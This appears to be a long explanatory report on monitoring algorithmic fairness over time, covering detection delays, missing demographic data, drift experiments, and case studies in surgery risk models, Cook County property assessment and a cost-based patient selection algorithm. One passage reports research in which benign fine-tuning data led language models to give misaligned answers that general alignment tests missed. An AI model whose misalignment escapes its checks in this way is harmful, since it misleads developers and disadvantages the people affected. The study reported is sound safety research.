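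An example from the thesis also shows a problem of fairness between individuals. In the first 1,000 decisions, a system accepts 50% of Group A and 35% of Group B, which is within the permitted gap. Some shields would then allow it to accept 50% of Group A and 72% of Group B in the next 1,000, because the second gap offsets the first. If Group B had the same number of applicants in each period, its overall rate would be 53.5%. But the later acceptances don't help the Group B applicants rejected in the first period, and two equally good applicants could get different decisions because they applied at different times. Overriding decisions by group is also open to the same legal objection as setting a separate cut-off for each group.

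### How long detection takes

Suppose a hiring model invites 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B to interview, which puts its impact ratio exactly at the four-fifths threshold. The employer needs about 385 people from each group for an ordinary test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. If ten people from Group B apply each week, reaching that number will take about 38 weeks. By then, about 38 people in Group B will have missed an interview they would have had at Group A's rate.

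| Selection rates | People needed per group | Wait at ten a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | about 90 | 9 weeks |
| 50% and 40% | about 385 | 38 weeks |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 | 3 years |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait. These figures are for a single test planned in advance, but a betting test can stop sooner if the gap turns out to be large. For rates of 50% and 40%, a gambler who knew the best stake from the start would need about 300 pairs on average to reach a wealth of 20, though the number would vary widely. A real gambler has to learn the stake along the way and would typically take longer.

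Monitoring can protect applicants from a moderate gap within weeks at a large employer, but perhaps not within a year at a small one. Better statistics can shorten the delay somewhat, but they can't make up for a lack of applicants. A small employer could act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms, or it could combine its records with those of other employers that use the same model. Neither option is ideal, but a week spent investigating a false alarm may well do less harm than nine months of unfair rejections.

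### When the data are missing or out of reach

Many organisations don't know which demographic group each person belongs to, or find out late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examined a nationwide US health dataset and found that demographic information arrived late for nearly three in four patients. The rate of delay varied by race, and estimates of disparity made before the missing information arrived could be inaccurate. Organisations can partly remedy this by recalculating old estimates as records fill in and reporting how complete each month's data are.

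An organisation can also estimate group membership, for example from names and addresses, but mistakes in the estimates tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, their true selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the estimate is wrong for 20% of each group, whether or not the applicant gets an interview. The apparent rates will be 48% and 42%, so the 10-point gap will look like 6 points, and detecting it will take nearly three times as many people. Asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to would avoid this if enough of them answered. The betting test can handle samples that over-represent some people, provided the auditor knows or can estimate by how much. The law may not allow an organisation to collect such data, however.

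Researchers call the lack of outcome data for rejected people the *selective labels* problem. An employer can compare the people it hired from two groups, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that this can hide the true disparity between the groups. A system could accept similar people from both groups while wrongly rejecting many more from one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy measured only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most.

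One option is to predict the missing outcomes with a model, though its errors then become part of the fairness estimate. Another is to calculate a range of possible values. In the hiring example at the start, the employer invited 30 of Group B's 100 applicants, and 24 of them were suitable. If none of the 70 rejected applicants was suitable, the true positive rate is 100%, and if all of them were, it is 26%. Assuming that rejected applicants were at most half as likely to be suitable as invited ones raises the lower end to 46%. The range is still wide because the employer doesn't know how many rejected applicants were suitable.

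The most informative remedy is probably to accept a few people at random whom the system would have rejected, and see how they do. This costs a lender money and might be unacceptable in bail decisions. An organisation that can't do any of this can still monitor selection rates, though they don't measure errors.

Even when outcomes arrive, they may be late. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses COMPAS, the reoffending tool, to demonstrate a monitor that updates as predictions and outcomes come in. With the two-year period that ProPublica used, a new arrest immediately identifies someone as a reoffender, but confirming that someone has not reoffended takes the full two years. Early data would therefore contain far too many reoffenders. The monitor could wait until each person's two years are up, but its results would then describe decisions made two years earlier. In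 the meantime, an organisation can track selection rates. It can also track early signs, such as a borrower's first missed payment, if it has checked that they predict the final outcome equally well in each group.

Dividing people into many subgroups means more comparisons, and so more chances of a false alarm. With ten groups, Chugg and colleagues' betting test needs only nine bets, each comparing one group with the next, and they offset the added risk by raising the target wealth from 20 to 180. Because winnings grow exponentially, reaching the higher target takes only about 73% longer at the same growth rate.

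The shortage of people is worse. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, the median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the group of uninsured black patients had 30. Missed diagnoses can be measured only among patients who are ill, so the smallest racial group typically supplied about nine. With so few, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 60 percentage points or more. The average gap between age groups was 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease, but the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was 33. Roy and colleagues want auditors to report the detectable gap beside every result, so that readers don't conclude there is no disparity when there is too little data to detect one.

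Monitoring is harder for outside auditors, who may only be able to submit test cases and see the outputs. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many queries such an audit needs. After each query, the auditor checks whether the evidence favours a gap above or below 5 percentage points, and gives up after at most 4,000 queries. They tested three levels of access: yes-or-no decisions, probability scores, and logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

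The audit took an average of 2,349 queries with decisions alone and 708 with logits for a model with a 9.2-point gap in selection rates between men and women. For a model with a 17.2-point gap, it took 191 queries with decisions alone and 77 with logits. But audits that use scores or logits test for a gap in those numbers, which isn't quite the same as a gap in decisions.

Equal opportunity was harder to audit. For two models with gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points in true positive rates, audits using only decisions were inconclusive in 80% and 70% of runs. Giving the auditor scores or logits didn't reliably help. A simple test that used the whole query budget judged these cases correctly every time, so stopping early saved queries mainly when the answer was clear. Pitsiorlas and colleagues used approximate stopping thresholds, without the betting test's guarantee against false alarms. Their auditor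 also drew test cases from a fixed set of records, so repeating the audit could reveal that a vendor had changed the model, but detecting a change in the applicants would require the deployer's own logs.

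## Experiments on whether bias removal lasts

Ongoing monitoring is worth the effort only if corrected systems sometimes become unfair again. Researchers can test this without waiting years for a real system to change. They remove bias from a model built on stored records, measure the gap between groups, then change the population or the model and measure the gap again.

### One correction in eight settings

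Narla used Fairlearn's tool to adjust thresholds to aim for demographic parity in eight evaluations. Each evaluation used up to three types of model, for 21 combinations in total. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points, for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Prediction | Groups | Gap before | Gap after |
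|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Income (US census survey) | Race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam (same records, prepared differently) | Race | 34.2 | 1.4 |
| School maths results | Sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Use of healthcare | Race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Default on consumer loans | Income band | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Default on farm loans | Type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

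Of the 21 combinations, 14 started with a gap above 20 points, and the correction narrowed the gap in 9 of them. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points, by at most 2.2 points. Two of those three were farm-loan models, where the groups were types of business rather than types of people. Narla advises developers to measure the original gap before correcting it, which seems sensible even on this limited evidence.

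The five failures among the large gaps came more from measurement than from the correction. The COMPAS test records included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the metric compares the two most extreme groups regardless of their size. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the correction narrowed the gap for all six models on the reoffending and income data. For gradient boosting, the gap fell from 36.1 to 20.0 points on reoffending and from 30.2 to 7.8 on income.

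The fifth failure involved a model of school results that had almost memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records didn't suit new pupils. Its gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With thresholds chosen on records kept out of training, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

In the consumer-loan experiment, the correction nearly closed the gap between income groups by raising predicted default rates in every group. Before the correction, the model predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers, so the gap was only 2.4 points, but it flagged the lowest-income quarter 2.8 times as often as the highest. Afterwards, it flagged about 40% of each quarter, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that relied on those predictions would refuse far more people at every income level. This is levelling down, closing a gap by making the better-treated group worse off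 while helping nobody. Part of the increase came from the tool's goal of being equally accurate about defaulters and repayers, but Narla didn't measure how much.

### A drift of fixed size

The stored data contained no record of a system in use, so Narla tested the CUSUM monitor on simulated drift. The monitor adds up the amounts by which a model's gap exceeds a 10-point limit. In the simulation, each model's gap moved 60% of the way from its corrected value back to its original one over a series of steps. The monitor flagged nine of the 21 models within two steps of deployment and another five at seven or eight steps into the shift. It never flagged the other seven.

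These numbers don't measure how common drift is, because the size of each correction determined the size of the drift. The gap for the first bar-exam model in the table had to rise from 3.0 points back to 22.3, far above the limit. The healthcare model's gap could only reach 6.0. For the farm-loan model, moving back towards the original value narrowed the gap. Six of the seven models that triggered no alarm had gaps below 10 points throughout, so there was nothing for the monitor to detect. The seventh model's gap reached about 13 points, but the simulation ended before enough excess had built up to trigger an alarm.

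The nine early alarms weren't caused by drift either, because those models were already above the limit when they were deployed. One of them, a census model, had improved from 29.0 to 19.3 points, which an auditor at launch might well have recorded as a success. Catching such cases immediately is useful, but three of the nine models would have started below the limit if Narla had left out the tiny groups or chosen the thresholds on held-out records.

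### Four years in one country

The best experimental evidence about real change still comes from an older paper, *Retiring Adult* (2021), and it favours design. Ding, Hardt and colleagues wanted to replace Adult, a dataset drawn from a 1994 US survey and used in more than 300 papers on fairness. They built new datasets for every state and every year from 2014 to 2018, using the American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey by the Census Bureau.

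Researchers trained a model on national data from 2014 to predict who earned more than $50,000. They also made three corrected versions, one by changing the data, one by using the constrained training method of Agarwal and colleagues, and one by adjusting the thresholds. They then tested all four models on data from each later year without retraining. Accuracy fell slightly over time, but the gap between groups stayed essentially constant, with or without a correction. A model that met demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018. The researchers found similar results for equal opportunity and when predicting other outcomes, such as employment and public health insurance.

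Three different kinds of correction lasted through real change in a large population. Anyone who had read only the arguments for monitoring would probably have expected them to fail.

Ding and colleagues trained models in one state and tested them in the other 49, and found that accuracy and the gap between groups could each rise or fall. A model with adjusted thresholds could satisfy demographic parity in the state where it was trained but not in others. Even when models were trained and tested in the same state, threshold adjustment reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others.

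Chen and colleagues later found a likely reason in the same survey. States differed mostly in people's characteristics, while within a state, it was mostly the outcome that changed over time, meaning the share of people earning above the threshold. If that share rises by a similar amount in both groups, their selection rates rise together and the gap between them hardly changes. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) extended the comparison to data from 2015 to 2021 and again found less change between years than between places.

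Even when a model's fairness gap is stable, a developer's knowledge of which settings produce fair results can go out of date. *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations* (2024) trained models to predict which software settings would produce fair results. When the census data were a year newer, 40% of these models had no predictive value. When the data were three to four years newer, 60% (12 of 20) had none. So a lender whose old model is still fair could choose poor settings when building its replacement.

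Four years is also a short period, and 2014 to 2018 were years of steady economic growth in the United States. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) studied a much longer interval in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, training models on the old Adult data and testing them on survey data from 2014 and 2015. Their metric adds together the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

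| Training method | 1990s data | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| LAFTR | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.9 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| CUMA | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the second guesses correctly. LAFTR uses a similar method on the first model's internal representation of each person. By 2015, LAFTR's benefit had disappeared, while adversarial debiasing had kept about half of its benefit.

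This doesn't contradict Ding and colleagues, because few organisations would leave a model untouched for twenty years. The task had changed too. In 1994, 76% of earners made less than $50,000. By 2018, about 37% of the people in the newer income dataset made more than that. The two datasets also came from different surveys, so some of the change may reflect how the Census Bureau collected the answers.

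### Training for an unknown population

Wang and colleagues designed CUMA, the method in the table's last row, to keep a model fair when the data shift. Ordinary fairness training gives both groups similar error rates on the training data. But one group's errors may rise more steeply when conditions change, so that even a small shift reopens the gap. During training, CUMA measures this steepness for each group and penalises the model when the groups differ.

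It had the smallest gap in every column, but its gap still grew by 3.4 points by 2015, compared with 4.2 points for adversarial debiasing. Most of its lead in the later years came from starting with a smaller gap.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, proposed robust fairness regularisation, or RFR. It penalises a model if small changes to its internal weights would noticeably alter either group's average prediction, on the theory that a change in the data acts much like a change in the weights. Unusually, they tested time and place separately. These are the gaps in selection rates between men and women for the income prediction:

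| Training method | Trained on 2016, tested on 2018 | Trained on Michigan, tested on California |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Fairness penalty | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| RFR | 1.4 | 1.4 |

RFR did best over time, while adversarial debiasing did best across states, so a developer who looked at only one column could pick the wrong method for the other situation. Because the figures cover only the new population, they can be used to rank the methods but not to measure how much any gap had grown.

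Jiang and colleagues also created artificial shifts of increasing strength in the Adult data. RFR's gap was 0.4 points under the mildest shift and 1.8 under the strongest, compared with 1.3 for adversarial debiasing under the strongest. They explain that RFR relies on an approximation that works for mild shifts. This is a problem for developers, who can't know in advance how strong a shift will be.

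*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* addresses a narrower problem, a change in the mix of groups. Its method, STABLE, trains 30 models, each on data reweighted to match a population with a different mix. It then blends the models so that the overall selection rate stays near a chosen target whatever the mix turns out to be.

The researchers trained STABLE on Californians and tested it in 11 other states. In every state, it stayed closer to the target than the other methods did. Models with constrained training or adjusted thresholds fell below the target in states with more white residents. STABLE's rate still varied somewhat, because states differ in more than their racial mix. On the Adult data, it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the developers required a very small gap in selection rates.

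Developers can also adapt a model to one population instead of preparing it for every possible one. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) addresses cases where outcome rates change within groups, and proposes adjusting a model's outputs for the population it is about to serve. This is less ambitious than training for unknown populations and probably more practical, but it requires finding out what the new population is like, which is already part of the work of monitoring.

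### A recession written into the data

Ding and colleagues' survey years included no recession. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) used a lending dataset covering 2015 to 2024 that included a simulated recession. The dataset was "built to mirror" real economic and demographic change. Unemployment among its borrowers jumps from about 5% to over 15% in 2020 and 2021, and the default rate climbs from about 15% in 2015 to over 23% in 2024.

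For each test year, John trained a new model on data from all earlier years. The gap between racial groups in positive predictions ranged from about 1 to 3 points, and the gap in true positive rates from about 1 to 8. The gaps varied most during the simulated recession. Recalibrating the model separately for each group reduced the gap in positive predictions by an average of 2.6 points without making the model worse at ranking borrowers by risk.

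The experiment is a reasonable illustration of how a downturn might disturb fairness, but weak evidence that one does. The models caught very few of the borrowers who defaulted, because John counted a default as predicted only when its estimated probability passed 50%. So few positive predictions left little room for a large gap. John also retrained the model every year, so the population and the model changed together. The bias was removed only after the drift, so the experiment doesn't show whether an earlier correction would have lasted. John proposes testing on real banking data next.

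### Language models after fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of a particular task. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that removing biased examples before fine-tuning may not be a sufficient precaution.

Researchers fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 questions and answers in which choosing by sex is normal, such as advice on breeding animals. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about equality between men and women. Another AI model scored each answer for misalignment, meaning conflict with human values. The share of answers above a fixed score rose from between 0.6% and 3.4% before fine-tuning, depending on the model, to between 29.2% and 51.1% afterwards.

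General alignment tests showed almost no change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem. In a parallel experiment on privacy, mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but adding good examples from the affected subject did. Developers can only use that remedy if they know which subject is at risk, and few people would think to check a model for workplace sexism after teaching it about livestock.

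Bakman and colleagues had an AI model write the training examples and test questions in pairs, so that a habit learned from the examples would give wrong answers on the questions. Their percentages therefore show what can happen rather than what usually happens. However, they also found the effect with Dolly, an existing public dataset for fine-tuning.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers learned a set of changes that reduced stereotyping in base versions of Llama and Mistral, then loaded them into versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Stereotyping fell in those versions too, and they did about as well as before on other tasks. The researchers infer that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased as well.

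The experiment shows that a correction can transfer between related models, but it doesn't show that the correction survives further training. In the experiment, the correction was added after fine-tuning, whereas an employer who fine-tunes a corrected model does the fine-tuning second.

An update meant to reduce one bias can increase another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four correction methods to ten models and measured stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race. Corrections aimed at one of these often affected the others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to be fairer about gender. Their average accuracy across the bias tests rose by 2.8% to 3.7%, but the average hid a significant drop in accuracy in all three models on ambiguous questions about people's physical appearance.

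In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), fine-tuning on many rewordings of biased prompts made all three models tested more resistant to bias, with no significant loss in performance on ordinary questions. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) found that cleaning the fine-tuning data alone was not enough, because the data also has to counteract biases the model already has.

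None of these experiments followed a commercial model from one release to the next. A new release may change the training text, the fine-tuning and the built-in instructions at once, and customers usually can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Changed prompts

Changing the prompt doesn't alter the model, but it can undo a bias correction made through an instruction. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, compared models' biases before and after prompts adapted them to a task, and found that the two were closely related. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender when models worked out whom a pronoun referred to. In question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion. The researchers also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. They suggest correcting the underlying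 model instead, which is an argument for removing bias before launch.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reports hiring experiments in which anti-bias instructions failed once the prompts became realistic. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The bias that appeared always favoured black over white candidates and women over men. The justifications in the models' written reasoning sounded neutral, so reading them would not have exposed the bias.

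Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender held up much better. Edits derived from artificial examples still worked on real CVs, and they also reduced bias when a CV had no name but mentioned a historically black college. This is good evidence that a correction can keep working when the prompt changes. It may not keep working in a new version of the model, which may represent race and gender differently.

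### Why place, time and updates need separate tests

Benchmarks are useful for comparing corrections under the same shift, and one clear failure disproves the claim that fairness will always last. But benchmarks can't show how often deployed systems become unfair, because researchers choose the shifts. They also leave out feedback and recruiters who override the scores.

Averaging over different kinds of change would make the evidence even less useful. Ding and colleagues' results would average out to "moderately stable", which is wrong both for a lender that stays in one state and for one that expands into ten. A lender entering a new state should test its model there before launch, even if the model has held up well over time in its home state. It should test again after updating the model, even if its customers haven't changed.

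An organisation that keeps its old model can separate the effects of time and updates in its own system. Suppose a hiring model had a 3-point gap last year, and its replacement has a 9-point gap this year. If the old model has a 4-point gap on this year's applicants, the change in applicants accounts for about 1 point of the increase and the update for the other 5, so the employer should investigate the update first.

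## Evidence from surgery, property tax and patient selection records

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) compared unchanged and updated versions of the same models over ten years of surgery. Two other studies examined property tax and patient selection systems whose outputs affected real people.

### Ten years of veterans' surgery

Davis and colleagues used records of 1,739,666 operations at facilities run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They based the models' design on a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons that helps patients and surgeons decide about an operation. They then ran the models on operations from 2014 to September 2023. For each quarter, they compared black patients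 with white patients, and women with men. The models did not use race as an input.

The researchers left one version of each model unchanged. They recalibrated the other version, adjusting its predicted risks without retraining it, whenever a monitor detected that those risks had become less reliable for patients as a whole. They did this twice for the mortality model, four times for the pneumonia model and six times for the readmission model. The monitor did not take race or sex into account, and hospitals usually maintain their models the same way.

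In the table, accuracy is the share of patients the model put on the correct side of a risk cut-off, and calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happened.

| Model, groups and metric | Gap in the unchanged model | Effect of recalibration on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, race, accuracy | Stable | None |
| Pneumonia, race, accuracy | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
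| Readmission, sex, accuracy | Widened | Returned to about its starting size |
| Mortality, sex, accuracy | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, sex, accuracy | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia, sex, calibration | Narrowed | Larger than in the unchanged model |

Drift therefore widened some gaps and narrowed another, and updates aimed at overall performance restored fairness in some cases but not others.

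The last row is less worrying than it looks, because recalibration improved the predictions for both sexes. The unchanged pneumonia model had become less well calibrated for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed through accidental levelling down. Recalibration then helped men more than women, and the gap ended up larger than in the unchanged model. Men accounted for 91% of the operations.

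The accuracy figures for women can mislead too. In 2013 all three models were more accurate for women, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, mainly because they wrongly flagged fewer healthy women. But the pneumonia model's true positive rate was about 18 points lower for women than for men, which a hospital monitoring only accuracy would have missed.

Recalibration restored the readmission model's accuracy, but the model then identified a smaller share of the patients who returned to hospital than it had in 2013. The overall figures don't show this decline. A hospital that mainly wanted to find returning patients might reasonably have preferred the old version.

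Davis and colleagues ran these models on stored records rather than using them to guide care, so the results leave out how doctors would have responded and any feedback loop that might have followed. The study was exploratory. It tested many metrics without correcting for the number of tests, although it used a stricter significance level than usual (1%). Nobody had removed bias from the models in 2013, so the study can't show how long a correction lasts. It has an advantage over studies of simulated drift because it used real changes in patients and hospitals, including the disruption of 2020.

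Deployers also change how they use a model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began using the model on a much broader population, and the number rose to 136. Among patients like those in the original group, it was still only about 22. These figures aren't broken down by race or sex, but a fairness metric could easily jump for the same reason.

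### One valuation system in three housing markets

American local governments tax homes in proportion to an assessor's estimate of their value. If the assessor values a $100,000 home at its full price and a $500,000 home at only $350,000, the owner of the cheaper home pays a higher share of its value in tax. Economists call this price regressivity. Price isn't a protected attribute, but earlier research found that black and Hispanic owners also faced higher assessments, relative to market value, than white owners in the same jurisdiction.

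*Fairness Drift* (Meng Liu, 2026) examines home valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Until 2018 the county valued homes with a simple linear formula for each township, then adjusted the results manually without documenting the changes. A new assessor replaced this method with a machine-learning model and much more detailed location data. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Assessed values normally stay fixed for the three years between reassessments, while sale prices change.

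Liu measured regressivity as a slope:

slope = change in log(assessed value ÷ sale price) for each one-unit rise in log(sale price)

A one-unit rise in the logarithm means a price about 2.7 times as high, such as $543,000 compared with $200,000. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43. At that slope, an assessor who valued the $200,000 home at its full price would value the $543,000 home at about 65% of its price.

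Even a perfect assessor would get a negative slope, because sale prices depend partly on luck. When a buyer overpays, the home looks both expensive and under-assessed. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

Chicago's slope might have changed after 2021 for reasons unrelated to the new system, such as the pandemic. Liu therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in areas the new system hadn't yet reached. For example, if Chicago's slope rose by 0.23 and the slope elsewhere by 0.01 over the same quarters, the estimated effect would be 0.22. The design assumes that the slopes would have moved in parallel without the new system. They had mostly moved in parallel before 2021, and Chicago's slope then jumped in the first quarter of the new values, whereas a housing trend would probably have changed it gradually.

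The estimated effect in Chicago was +0.216 (standard error 0.037), enough to remove about half the regressivity. In the example, the $543,000 home's assessment would rise from 65% to 81% of its price. Liu calculates that the owner of the $200,000 home would save about $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering that home's assessment. The effect lasted through 2022, when this comparison ended. It also remained after appeals, although owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win larger reductions.

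The standard error probably makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats Chicago and its suburbs as 38 separate townships when the county introduced the system in only three areas. A test designed for so few areas gives a p-value of 0.03, or 0.08 if the analysis leaves out neighbourhoods' racial composition. Liu also repeated the analysis as if each area in turn had received the reform in 2021. The estimated effect was largest for Chicago, but with three areas this test can't give a p-value below 0.33.

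Most of the improvement seems to have come from better predictions. The average error in Chicago's assessments fell from 40% to 28% of the sale price, with large reductions in both the cheapest and the most expensive areas. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) also uses property tax to question the common assumption that making a system fairer makes it less accurate.

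The 2021 system included one deliberate correction, which divided each township's predictions into fifths and moved each fifth towards recent sale prices. The assessor's office described this step as a way to prevent regressivity. The 2024 reassessment left this step out and still kept about two-thirds of the improvement since 2018. Liu can't say how much of the 2021 gain came from the correction, because the county hasn't published the model's intermediate predictions.

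The evidence on race is weaker and harder to interpret. Before the reform, among homes that sold for the same price, those in neighbourhoods with more black and Hispanic residents had lower assessments, because the old system had pulled them towards a low neighbourhood average. The reform reduced this difference, so it raised relative assessments in those neighbourhoods for a given price. The slope started at −0.415, and the estimated change was +0.130 (p = 0.12).

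An evaluation by Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago also found large improvements from 2019 to 2024, but it had no comparison group. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025) credits the reforms with saving middle- and lower-income owners $1.9 billion. The Real Deal's *Chicago tax assessor credited with some fixes to unfair system* (2025) instead says the previous assessor's valuations shifted $1.9 billion from the most expensive homes to everyone else between 2010 and 2018. It adds that the new assessments are too low on average compared with sale prices. Assessments can therefore be fair relative to one another even when their overall level is wrong.

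### What happened between reassessments

Liu also estimated the slope at three points in each cycle: when the county set the values, three years later with the old values still in force, and after the next reassessment. The last two columns use the same sales, so the difference between them comes from the new values. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Area and reassessment | Values when set | Same values three years later | New values |
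|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.443 (0.063) | −0.394 (0.069) | −0.204 (0.046) |
| Chicago, 2024 | −0.204 (0.046) | −0.263 (0.053) | −0.288 (0.037) |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | −0.228 (0.026) | −0.230 (0.024) | −0.210 (0.022) |
| Northern suburbs, 2025 | −0.210 (0.022) | −0.295 (0.023) | −0.194 (0.024) |
| Southern suburbs, 2020 (earlier system) | −0.463 (0.056) | −0.379 (0.063) | −0.356 (0.059) |
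| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.356 (0.059) | −0.385 (0.051) | −0.432 (0.043) |

In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 in 2020, before the county had changed any assessed values, because prices were rising fastest in cheap neighbourhoods. If the assessor values a home at $100,000 and its market price rises from $100,000 to $150,000, its assessment falls from 100% to 67% of its price. Many cheap homes had been over-assessed, so the rise in prices made the tax fairer.

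The overall slope is weak evidence for this drift. It changed by 0.08, and the combined standard error is about as large if the two estimates are treated as independent. The slope between neighbourhoods, where uneven price growth should matter, is better evidence. It moved from −0.226 (0.055) to −0.049 (0.057) over the same three years.

The new system, introduced in 2023, had no detectable effect on regressivity in the southern suburbs. The difference-in-differences estimate was +0.007, with a standard error of 0.033. Leaving out racial composition changes the estimate to −0.012 (standard error 0.027). Liu attributes this partly to rising prices, which had already reduced regressivity somewhat. Price growth in the cheapest neighbourhoods also dropped from 19% in 2022 to 4% in 2023, and the new values were too high where prices had been rising fastest.

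This explanation seems plausible, but Liu doesn't claim to have proved all of it. Both comparison areas already had the new system by 2023. Liu also had to build substitute models to study why accuracy hadn't improved, and in 2023 the more flexible one did slightly worse than a simple formula. The northern suburbs had no detectable gain in 2022 either (+0.042, standard error 0.029), probably because their assessments were already fairly accurate.

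The northern suburbs provide the clearest case of harmful drift. Their slope worsened from −0.210 to −0.295 while the 2022 values were in force, and the 2025 reassessment reversed the change. Reassessment had not helped the southern suburbs two years earlier. Both reassessments used the same general system, so studying only one could have led to the wrong conclusion about the algorithm. For this reason, Liu argues that the timing of audits should follow the market.

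In Chicago, about a quarter of the 2021 improvement had disappeared by 2024 while values were left unchanged, though this loss is also within the margin of error. This result is fairly favorable to design, since most of a large gain lasted three years.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the commercial healthcare model mentioned earlier, which used cost as a stand-in for need. American health systems used it to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The researchers compared 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model gave each patient a risk score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. Doctors considered others above the 55th.

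At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. The system did not use race, but hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

Several sensible checks would have missed this:

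- **Comparing predicted and actual costs.** The predictions were about equally good for both groups. In the top 5% of risk scores, average costs were $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients.
- **Comparing selection rates.** Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of white patients. By the four-fifths rule, the group at a disadvantage would have been white patients, with an impact ratio of about 0.63. Enforcing demographic parity would have *reduced* black patients' share to about 12%.
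- **Relying on doctors.** The patients who actually enrolled were 19.2% black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. The difference was small enough to be chance.

Running any of these checks more often would have produced the same reassuring results. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were, which the system was not built to predict.

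Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the next patients in line were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu say the increase would follow from replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the gain was smaller when Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7%, almost double, when it was chronic conditions.

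The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their study. The company then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company trained a new version to predict a combination of health and cost, using the same inputs and training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The improved version was still in development when the paper came out.

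### Comparing the three records

| | Surgery | Property tax | Patient selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the outputs affect people? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What researchers judged them against | Deaths, readmissions and pneumonia | Sale prices | Illnesses and test results |
| Main comparison | Unchanged and recalibrated models | Areas reassessed in different years | Black and white patients with the same score |
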